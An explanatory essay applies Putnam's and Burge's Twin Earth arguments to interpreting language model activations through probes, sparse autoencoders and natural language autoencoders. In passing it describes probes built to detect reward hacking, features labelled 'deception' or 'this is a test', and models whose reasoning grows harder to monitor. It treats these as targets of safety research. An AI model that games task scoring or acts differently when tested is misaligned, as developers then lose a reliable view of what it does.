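# Twin Earth and the content of a language model's internal states

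## A language model's internal states and the labels developers give them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, turn text into long lists of numbers and then turn those numbers back into text. Researchers who study these numbers label patterns in them with ordinary words. They might report that one pattern represents water and another represents deception, or the thought "this is a test". Such an interpretive label is a claim about content, which is what a word, a thought or an internal state is about, or what it represents as being so. Whether an internal state represents water might depend only on the numbers inside the model and how the model processes them. Or it might depend partly on the texts that people wrote, the world they wrote about and the community whose language they used. Philosophers have debated the same question about human beings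 since the 1970s, when Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that two people could be alike in every internal respect and still mean different things because their surroundings differed. The best-known case is Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and is called "water".

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then processes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In "she filled the kettle with water", the activation at "water" depends on that word and everything before it, so the same word has a different activation in a sentence about a flood. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, partly because nobody can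 understand either just by looking at it.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers puts the length of the list at somewhat over 10,000 numbers per token for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose exact dimensions Anthropic keeps secret. A list of 10,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and much of the research rests on the hypothesis that directions in this space stand for things. To find how far an activation h lies along a direction w, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, written w·h. A feature is a direction, or a single unit, that researchers treat as standing for one thing.

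People in AI often call any internal pattern of activity a representation. Chalmers reserves the word for patterns that stand for something else, as the numeral "2" stands for the number two. A developer can find a direction in a model's internal activity, and measure and change the activity along it, without having shown that the direction represents anything in this stricter sense.

### Probes

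A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off an activation. In its usual form it computes

logit = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the threshold. A logit above zero counts as a yes. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 3 means about 95 percent.

The values of w and b are learned from labelled examples. To build a probe for water, a researcher might collect two thousand sentences, half of them about water, run each one through the model and record the activation at the last token. Training then adjusts w and b until the logit is positive for the sentences about water and negative for the others. People can label the sentences by hand, a second language model can write sentences of each kind, or the researcher can use a small artificial world whose rules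 determine every label. Chalmers describes an example of the last method, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They knew where every tile was at every move, so they could train a probe for a proposition as specific as "there is a black tile on e4". Ground truth of that quality is much harder to get in realistic settings, as Chalmers points out, and harder still for a model's goals.

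The label "water" on a water probe names one of the two sets of sentences used to train it. Training can produce any direction that separates the two sets, so if the water sentences happened to be longer than the others, the probe could end up with a direction for sentence length.

A shortcut called difference-in-means can also find a direction. It skips the training and subtracts the average activation of one set of examples from the average of the other. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used it to look for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. The examples were simple pieces of synthetic code. To check what the resulting direction meant, the researchers looked up which passages of internet text activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design processors to be fast only when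 somebody runs the speed test, and another was about an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. This is better evidence than the code examples alone, because the direction responded to the theme in prose that looks nothing like the code.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. With a sparse autoencoder the researcher supplies no categories and names whatever comes out. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

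h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is a number for how strongly that direction is present, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the sum to match h as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). According to Chalmers, their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only around 100 active at any time, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable.

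The units come out of training without names. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the standard way to name one, which is to look at the snippets of text that activate it most strongly and the output words it directly makes more likely. One unit in Claude 3 Sonnet responded above all to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, Claude started talking about the bridge obsessively. The unit is named after the bridge because of both findings, though the name is slightly loose, since other bridges can activate the unit too. At this scale, Claude also does much of the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable.

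A label can correctly describe when a feature is active but mislead readers about what the feature represents. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may track a trait of the model's behaviour without representing sycophancy. The same doubt applies to any feature labelled "deception".

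Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic found a different problem with two features that both seemed to deserve the label "green". Similar texts activated them most strongly, both made green-related output words more likely, and both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Suppressing the second feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the first had no effect. The first fed later features concerned with the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

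Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, only one of which affected the output on a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when given only the top activating texts and 0.381 when also given a list of the later features that each candidate feeds. Anthropic picked look-alikes on purpose, so ordinary feature names are probably a better guide than these scores suggest. Still, the usual evidence for a name is surprisingly little help in telling which of several similar features will affect what the model does next.

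### Natural language autoencoders

One-word labels also leave out how concepts are combined and used. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, but the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the proposition could be a goal or a belief. A label that is a whole paragraph of English can at least express these differences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce such labels, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

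The method adds two copies of the model under study. One copy becomes the activation verbalizer, which describes the original model's activations in words. The researchers give it a fixed prompt, replacing the numbers for a placeholder token with the activation, and it writes a text of under 500 tokens. The other copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It receives only this text and outputs a list of numbers as its estimate of the activation.

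Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average over many activations of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's text, AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, and the double bars stand for distance. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on pairs of texts and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: each text it writes earns a higher reward the smaller the distance, and training makes well-rewarded texts more likely. The researchers report the result as a fraction of variance explained, equal to 1 minus the loss divided by the loss one would get by guessing the average activation every time. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

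Unmodified copies of the model make a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has not been trained to read an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the passage up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This alone typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. After full training, the verbalizer still wrote in the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs and bold topic headings.

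The paper acknowledges that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation to the content" of the activation. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "sand" and "water" wherever it wrote them, and the reconstructor swapped them back when reading. The reconstructions and the loss would stay the same. In some early runs without the warm start, the text did degenerate into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising.

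The verbalizer's output stays recognisable as English mostly because of its starting point and a penalty for drifting away from it. The verbalizer began as a copy of a model trained on human writing. It was then trained on summaries, which describe the passage the model was reading rather than the activation that the passage produced. In the researchers' tests, the explanations become more informative over training, but they also contain false details at a substantial rate.

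### How much rests on the labels

Developers have come to depend on such labels more over the past year. Anthropic's interpretability team used to have the long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now puts more of its effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming less informative, in which case developers would have to examine its activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of investigations into unwanted behaviour, which Lindsey writes often depend on what a model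 was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift toward practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Which kind of label developers use for a given purpose depends on how much computation it takes to produce. A probe needs one multiplication per activation, and Goodfire proposes using probes to watch for reward hacking in real time and pause a training run when they detect it. A verbalizer has to write hundreds of tokens per activation. Anthropic considers that impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, but has used verbalizers in pre-release audits, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers also continue to develop new instruments, such as the improved "Jacobian lens" for reading out concepts at intermediate layers, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe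 in the October *Circuits Updates*.

People act on the output of these tools. An engineer who sees "reward hacking" may stop an expensive run, and an auditor who reads "this is a test" will give a model less credit for behaving well.

### Information conditions and use conditions

Whether a label is correct depends on what gives the state its content, which a theory of content tries to explain. Chalmers finds that most such theories build on one or both of two principles. An information condition concerns what causes a state. On this view, a state represents X when it carries information about X, meaning that it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. For example, certain neurons represent edges of a particular orientation because they fire when such edges are present. A use condition concerns what the state causes. On this view, a state represents X, roughly, when it drives further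 processing and behaviour directed at X.

Chalmers matches information and use to two research methods. Probing tests for information, since a probe succeeds when the activation correlates with the property, and intervention tests for use. In the Othello network, researchers altered the activity that their probe read as a black tile on e4 so that it read as white, and the network then made moves that suited a white tile. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed both kinds of test. The two "green" features looked alike in tests for information and differed only when somebody intervened.

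A verbalizer's text needs the same two checks, because reconstruction provides neither. A high reconstruction score shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, whatever the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model used what the text described, with a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two outputs and added it to the model's own activation. When the scale was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, but it links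 the words in the label to something the model was using.

Few philosophers expect either information or use alone to determine what a state represents. Information works well as an account of perception but poorly for abstract matters such as addition or democracy, while use is often compatible with several candidate contents. Theories also disagree about whether the relevant correlations are those that held while the system was learning or those that hold now.

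When a model handles only text, the nearest cause of its "water" activation is the word "water" or the words around it, and the nearest effect is more words. Probes and interventions both operate on this text-to-text part of the causal chain. The liquid itself is further back, connected to the text through the people who drank it, swam in it and wrote about it. Determining the activation's content therefore requires knowing what the liquid is if a theory counts this longer chain, but not if it counts only the nearest causes and effects.

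## Putnam's and Burge's arguments that surroundings fix meaning

Most theories of meaning before the 1970s held that understanding a word such as "water" consists in what goes on in a person's mind, and that what goes on there also determines which substance the word applies to. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that these two ideas cannot both be right. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a related argument about thoughts, using a case in which only other people's use of a word varies.

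### Two assumptions about meaning

The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Meaning must include more than extension. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. Philosophers called this further part of meaning the intension, and usually took it to be a concept. They also assumed that two words could not express the same concept and yet be true of different things. Putnam points out that nobody had ever argued for this assumption.

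He finds two assumptions underneath the traditional view:

1. Knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
2. The meaning of a word determines its extension.

Some philosophers, including Gottlob Frege, had held that meanings are abstract objects that many people can grasp, and so are not mental. This makes little difference here, because they still thought of grasping a meaning as something an individual mind does.

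In a longer essay, "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam distinguishes wide from narrow psychological states. Jealousy of your neighbour is a wide state, because you can be in it only if the neighbour exists. A narrow state doesn't require anything to exist except the person who is in it. Traditional philosophers had narrow states in mind, perhaps without noticing how much of everyday psychology this rules out. On that reading, the two assumptions together imply that a word must have the same extension for two speakers in exactly the same narrow state. Twin Earth is a counterexample in which two speakers are in the same narrow state but use a word with different extensions.

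### Twin Earth

Putnam asks the reader to imagine a planet almost exactly like Earth, where some of the people speak English. The liquid in its seas and lakes, which they call "water", is not H₂O but a different liquid with a very long formula, which he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst just as well.

Travellers from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. So far this is an ordinary difference in meaning, like "chips" meaning one thing in London and another in New York.

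Putnam makes the story a problem for the traditional view by moving it back to 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar₁ is a typical English speaker on Earth and Oscar₂ is his counterpart on Twin Earth. They have the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and Oscar₁ has no belief about his "water" that Oscar₂ lacks about his. Yet the extension of "water" on Earth was H₂O in 1750, just as it was in 1950, and on Twin Earth it was XYZ. The two men therefore understood the word differently, although their scientists would have taken about fifty years to discover this.

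Putnam argues that the extension of "water" was the same in 1750 as in 1950, based on how people explain the word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water". The speaker means that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and presumes that this is also the stuff that people nearby usually call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker takes the explanation back. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. An Englishman of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. He would have made no mistake if "water" had then applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, since it would have covered both H2O and XYZ.

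He makes this precise by comparing two readings of the explanation "this is water", where W ranges over possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been:

- For every W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff that "this" picks out *in W*.
- For every W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff that "this" picks out *in the actual world*.

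If speakers intended the reading that ends "in W", then XYZ would be water in a world whose lakes held XYZ. Putnam thinks they intend the other reading, on which a liquid in any world is water only if it is the same liquid as the sample in front of them. Since that sample is H₂O, nothing could be water without being H₂O, even though people had to discover this by experiment. The philosopher Saul Kripke had reached the same view of such words, which he called rigid.

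In his 1975 essay, Putnam also considers a piece of metal that would have passed every test for gold Archimedes knew, but that a modern laboratory can easily tell from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and on Putnam's view he would have been wrong by what his own word for gold meant. If we had run the modern experiments while he watched, he would have seen the metal melt or conduct differently from everything else he called gold, and would have begun to doubt that it was gold. This is a guess about what a speaker would say, and Putnam admits that he can't be certain about ancient Greek, though he has no such doubts about modern English. The argument also depends on the assumption that later science describes the same things as earlier science, only better. Putnam says that philosophers who reject this assumption should stop talking about extensions altogether, since a word's extension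 is just what the word is *true* of.

### Elms, aluminum and the division of linguistic labor

In 1750 neither planet had experts on its liquid, so the difference in what the two Oscars mean comes entirely from the samples around them. In Putnam's other cases, meaning also depends on other people.

Suppose that metallurgists on both Earth and Twin Earth can tell aluminum pans from molybdenum ones, but nobody else can. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is the common metal, pans are made of it, and the names "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are swapped. Oscar and his Twin Earth counterpart, who know no metallurgy, can be in the same psychological state when they say "aluminum", even though Oscar's word is true of aluminum and his counterpart's is true of molybdenum.

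Putnam's elm example needs little science fiction. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms. To answer anyone who insists that the two concepts must differ somewhere, he imagines a Twin Earth where the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped and where he has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. When the duplicate says "elm", he means beech. Putnam concludes, "Cut the pie any way you like, 'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

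The division of linguistic labor, as Putnam calls it, makes this possible. Many people care whether a wedding ring is gold, but few could test it. They can still use the word because they can rely on people who know how to check. The community as a whole can recognise gold, even though most of its members can't. Nobody has to consult an expert to use the word "chair", and the same was true of "water" before chemistry. Putnam guesses that every linguistic community has at least some words that depend on experts. He compares these words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, whereas earlier philosophers had thought of words as being like hammers, which one person can use alone.

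So a word's extension can depend on the sample it was introduced for and on the experts its users rely on, and either can fix the extension without the other. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, isolates the role of samples. He calls an expression Twin-Earthable if someone can use it without deference (leaving it to others to settle what it applies to) and a twin's matching use could still have a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, for example, but "zero" is not.

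### Premises and objections

Put as a list, the argument about 1750 runs as follows:

1. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. Oscar₁'s "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not determine the extension of the speaker's words (from 1 and 2).
4. Words that differ in extension differ in meaning.
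5. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not determine what the speaker's words mean (from 3 and 4).

A common objection to premise 1 is that the Oscars could not be duplicates, because human bodies contain a lot of water and Oscar₂ would have XYZ in his blood and brain instead. This is correct about the water story, as Burge (1982) concedes in *Other Bodies*, but he points out that it doesn't matter, because the story can be told about aluminum or elms, which need not be in the twins' bodies. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, makes the same change to the story, though he rejects much of the other reasoning in *Other Bodies*. Putnam had said from the start that his stories did not depend on exact copies. To sustain the objection, someone would have to find a difference in the twins' bodies that accompanies every such word, and there is none in the elm case, since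 only other people's usage has changed.

Others deny premise 2 and say that XYZ is another kind of water. "Water" might mean a colourless, drinkable liquid that boils at 100 °C, in which case both Oscars' words are true of both liquids. Burge takes it as obvious that XYZ is not water. He warns that anyone who calls it water will also have to count look-alikes of aluminum and helium as aluminum and helium, which he finds completely implausible. The challenge is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about cases, and Burge offers little else here to persuade someone who doesn't share that judgment.

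Premise 4 is the easiest to give up, because some ordinary words are exceptions to it. When the twins each think "I have a headache", "I" refers to a different person for each, yet nobody says that they have different concepts of themselves. Philosophers call such words indexical. Putnam even thought that "water" has a hidden indexical part, roughly "the same liquid as the stuff around here", so one could say that the Oscars' words have the same meaning but different extensions. He preferred to say that the meanings differ, and he argued for this with an example. Suppose Twin Earth's word for its liquid slowly changed its sound to "quaxel". Changing a word's sound doesn't change its meaning, so if the Oscars' words had the same meaning, "quaxel" would mean the same as our "water" while naming a different liquid. By the same reasoning, one person's "elm" could mean the same as another's "beech".

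Nine years later, Putnam (1982) took a less strict view in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, writing that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same word depends on why he is translating it. Premise 4 therefore seems to be partly a decision about how to use the word "meaning". The result about extension in step 3 does not depend on that decision, and many internalists accept that result while holding that the twins also share a narrow content.

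### The arthritis case

Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he was even willing to suppose that the two Oscars had the same thoughts. Burge's 1979 case is about thoughts from the start and has three steps.

The case begins with a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

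Next, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he first reports his fear to the doctor, his body goes through exactly the same physical events. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same words. But in this community doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh. In both communities he picked up the word from casual conversation or reading, and no one ever said anything to him that would have shown him which ailments it covers.

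In the last step, Burge concludes that the man in this other community has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, he knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which we might put as "I have tharthritis in my thigh", and which may well be true. His beliefs have changed even though everything inside him has stayed the same. The doctor's correction does not create the difference, since, as Burge remarks, the man could have dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear, before the doctor corrected him.

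Burge's arthritis case changes much less than Twin Earth does. The thigh and the ailment are the same in both communities, whereas Putnam's water story replaces every lake and ocean. Putnam's example of swapping the names of the elm and the beech is closer to Burge's case, but its speaker is merely ignorant, while Burge's patient has a mistaken idea of what arthritis is. The word also doesn't have to name a natural kind, meaning a kind of stuff or thing with a hidden nature for science to discover. "Mortgage" doesn't name one, but someone might think that any large loan is a mortgage and say he has a mortgage on his car, and lenders in another country could really use the word that way.

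In *Other Bodies*, Burge claims that the reasoning extends to virtually all beliefs, hopes and other attitudes. McKinsey disputes this in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, arguing that the arthritis case does not show that every description of what someone believes depends on the community. This criticism of the general claim seems fair, since a single case shows only that some contents depend on the community. How many others do must depend on how many concepts people use without fully understanding them.

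According to a review of Burge's collected papers, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that thoughts are in the head but that external reality partly determines which thoughts they are. His view therefore differs from Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". Similarly, a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery may be physically identical and both be in somebody's wallet, but only the genuine note came from the mint.

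### Whether the patient is only wrong about a word

The steps of the arthritis argument are:

1. In our community, the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. A man with the same body, experiences and physical history could live in a community whose word "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints.
3. That man would have no beliefs that involve the concept of arthritis.
4. So two people can be alike in every internal respect and differ in the contents of their beliefs (from 1, 2 and 3).
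5. Beliefs with different contents are different mental states.
6. So what is inside a person does not determine which mental states the person is in (from 4 and 5).

Most objections are to premise 1. Dierig calls it a dubious intuition that anyone could believe he has arthritis in the thigh, since arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. He cites the philosophers Tim Crane and Kent Bach as critics. On a more charitable description, the patient has a sensible belief about his thigh and a false belief that the word "arthritis" applies to what he has there. His counterpart has the same belief about his own thigh and also thinks the word applies, but in his community he is right. The two men would then differ only in whether they know what the word means in their own language, and no thought about the disease would depend on the community.

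The patient's response to the correction counts against this. If he had been thinking of tharthritis all along, his belief was true and the doctor has only taught him a word. He should reply that he still has the condition he was worried about, whatever doctors call it. Instead, he accepts that his belief was false and starts wondering what is wrong with his thigh, because he wanted his word to mean what it means for everyone else. He may well have a false belief about the word too, but that is compatible with premise 1.

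The objection also applies to more cases than its supporters might like. The patient uses the same word, with the same faulty understanding, for the trouble in his thigh and in his wrists. If that understanding stops him from having thoughts about arthritis, then he was not thinking about arthritis when he believed that his wrists were affected, and most of us are not thinking about mortgages, viruses or inflation either. Some philosophers accept a version of this and argue that a rational person who makes the patient's mistake cannot have the concept. Frances (2016) examines that argument across the various Twin Earth cases and concludes that it has many flaws and cannot be repaired in a way that casts doubt on externalism.

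The patient's reaction shows only that we would ordinarily describe him as having believed something false about arthritis, and that he would describe himself the same way. An internalist can reply that ordinary descriptions of belief are a poor guide to his psychology. Still, anyone who rejects premise 1 because the patient misunderstood a definition needs a separate reply to the elm case. A person who knows only that elms are a common kind of tree has not misunderstood anything. If she hears that the elms in the park are dying and believes it, her belief is about elms, not beeches.

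### Thoughts about water

In 1982 Burge returned to Twin Earth to argue that the twins differ in their thoughts as well as in what their words mean. In his version, chemists on both planets know what their liquids are, but a man called Adam and his twin do not. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His twin says the same words to himself but hopes that there is some twater, Burge's name for the liquid on Twin Earth.

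Burge argues that Adam and his twin have different thoughts, rather than the same thought applied to different liquids. He accepts that the same thought can sometimes apply to different things. If Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome, his state of mind would have been the same had an identical-looking apple with a rotten core been in its place, though his belief would have been false. "Water" works differently from "this apple". If it meant "the liquid around here", Adam could travel to Twin Earth, point at a river of XYZ and correctly say "that's water". He would in fact be wrong, so the word keeps its extension when he travels and is not indexical. The difference between the two men therefore lies in the concept itself. Some of their beliefs also don't concern any particular sample. If a prankster convinces each of them that water lacks oxygen, Adam's belief is false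 and his twin's is true, because XYZ contains no oxygen.

Two arguments support the claim that the twin lacks the concept of water. First, he has had no normal way of acquiring it, since neither he nor anyone he has ever met has been in contact with water. Second, if he did think about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as the belief that the stuff in his glass is water. Yet he formed these beliefs in the same way Adam formed his and acts on them just as successfully, so there is no reason to count him wrong and Adam right.

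Dierig finds both arguments weak. The claim about acquisition relies on a theory of how people acquire concepts, and Burge never defends one. As for truth, a man who is wrong about which liquid is nearby can do equally well, as long as he can drink it. Dierig instead argues from translation. When the twin says "there is water within one kilometre", the sentence is true in his language. The same sentence would be false in our English, because there is only XYZ nearby. A correct translation of a true sentence must also be true, so our sentence does not translate his, and the belief he expresses is about twater.

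This is a better argument, though it shows only which belief the twin expresses. He might also have a belief about water that he can't express in his language. The natural reason to think so would be that he associates the same images and tests with both concepts. Dierig replies that, by this rule, everyone who can't tell elms from beeches would have a matching belief about beeches for every belief about elms, which is absurd.

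### How much contact a thought requires

In *Brains in a vat* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant crawling over sand and leaving, by chance, a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He expects most people to agree, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him. People can see the line as Churchill, but they supply that interpretation themselves.

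Resemblance is not enough to make the line a picture of Churchill, because the line also resembles other caricatures and an actor made up to look like him. Nor is resemblance necessary, since the printed name "Churchill" looks nothing like the man. An intention to draw Churchill would help, but only someone who can already think about him can have that intention, and what makes the thought about him would still need explaining. A cartoonist has some connection to Churchill himself, if only through newspaper photographs, and the ant does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle as a causal constraint, under which a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.

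Burge tests what having the concept of water requires by imagining Adam in a world with no water and no other speakers. Adam has the same bodily history and still produces the word "water", but nothing makes it mean water rather than twater or countless other things. Adding either water or other speakers would probably be enough. A man on his own could have the concept if he had dealt with water and had a few elementary true beliefs about it. A member of a community that had always been under an illusion about its lakes and rivers could also have it, as long as the community's chemical theories distinguished water from the alternatives. Burge is even inclined to think that chemists can form a concept of a substance before anyone has encountered it, as seems to have happened when they predicted substances that were discovered only later.

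Other externalists also claim that a person can have a concept such as water only after interacting with instances of it. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* distinguishes this claim from the view that twins can differ in content. Burge's examples support the view about twins but not the stronger claim. On his account, someone who had never seen or touched water could still think about it, provided she had learned the word from people who had.

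## Twin Earth rebuilt for a language model

Putnam and Burge wrote about people, who can drink from a lake or see a doctor. A model that handles only text can do neither, so their cases need some changes before they apply to it. The closest published version is a short passage in Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) about two physically identical thinkers that take in and produce only text. He holds that the one on Earth refers to H₂O and the one on Twin Earth to XYZ. He adds that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their surroundings could not make the same difference. He doesn't say how such a pair of models would arise, and the details matter because a model has several kinds of surroundings.

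### Two worlds with the same training text

Suppose that developers on Earth train a model on everything written in English up to 1750, and that developers on Twin Earth do the same. The date is Putnam's, and it matters even more for a model than for his two Oscars, because modern training data would include chemistry textbooks. These would give different formulas on the two planets, so the models would learn different things. Before 1750, nobody had written anything that distinguished the two liquids. Putnam already asks readers to accept that the two Oscars have the same interior monologue, and it is a small further step to suppose that the two planets' writers produced the same letters, sermons and ships' logs. The two sets of training data then match character for character, although the liquid on Earth was H₂O and the liquid on Twin Earth was XYZ.

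Both teams then run the same training code, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. A starting number called the seed fixes the random choices made during training. With the same code, seed and order of data, the two runs should produce the same weights.

In practice, different chips often get different results from the same computation. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Different chips add in different orders, and they can also draw different random numbers from the same seed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights using a method that forces every operation into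 a fixed order and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. Anyone can replay a single training step on a different kind of machine and check that the result matches to the last bit.

The twin case needs less than this, because Twin Earth's computers can be exactly like Earth's. The "deterministic mode" of ordinary software, which repeats a computation exactly on the same kind of machine, would then be enough.

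### No method that sees only the model can tell the twins apart

Let T be the training procedure, which turns code c, seed s and ordered text D into weights θ. Earth's model has weights θ₁ and Twin Earth's has θ₂. Then

θ₁ = T(c, s, D) = θ₂

and the rest follows in a few steps.

1. An activation depends only on the weights and the input text x. Since the weights are the same, every activation is the same on both planets for every x.
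2. A probe's score is w·h + b. If researchers on both planets train their probes in the same way on the same labelled sentences, they get the same w and b, and therefore the same score for every activation h.
3. In an intervention, a researcher replaces h with an altered activation and lets the remaining layers run. The same alteration produces the same output on both planets.
4. More generally, let M be any method whose result depends only on the weights and the inputs, including a seed if M uses random numbers. Then M(θ₁, x) = M(θ₂, x).
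5. Suppose that a certain activation is about water on Earth and about twin water, meaning XYZ, on Twin Earth. M returns the same content for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

Therefore, no function of the weights and inputs can return different contents for the twins. This applies to probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers, and a larger autoencoder or a better verbalizer would not help. If the twins share some content, M could still return that content correctly.

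The mathematics is trivial, and the only controversial step is step 5, which supposes that the contents differ. An internalist will accept the first four steps and conclude that the two activations have the same content. An externalist will conclude that M also needs facts about the model's surroundings as input. Chalmers draws this conclusion about interpreting AI systems in general, but notes that it isn't obvious in advance which facts to include or how to specify them, and that sometimes nobody knows them.

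### A worked example

Take a model with activations of only three numbers. Each planet's developer trains a probe on sentences that are about what she calls "water" and sentences that are not, and both get w = (1, 1, −1) and b = −2. They then give their models a new sentence about filling a kettle, and both record the activation h = (2, 1, 0). The score is

logit = (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) − 2 = 1

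which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

Both developers write "water, 73 percent" in their notes. The developer on Earth is reporting that her model's activation is probably about water. In the language of Twin Earth, "water" refers to twin water, so the developer there is reporting that her model's activation is probably about twin water. If each activation is about its own planet's liquid, both developers are right.

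Suppose both developers set the first number in h to zero. In both models, the logit falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27. If Earth's model switches from predicting "boiled" to predicting "spilled", so does Twin Earth's. The developers could run thousands of such experiments and get identical results.

### Exact twins

Human twins who drink different liquids cannot be this similar, which is why Burge was ready to replace water with aluminum. The model version can keep Putnam's example of water and XYZ. Even if Earth's data centre uses water for cooling and Twin Earth's uses XYZ, the coolant doesn't affect the weights as long as the machines do their arithmetic correctly.

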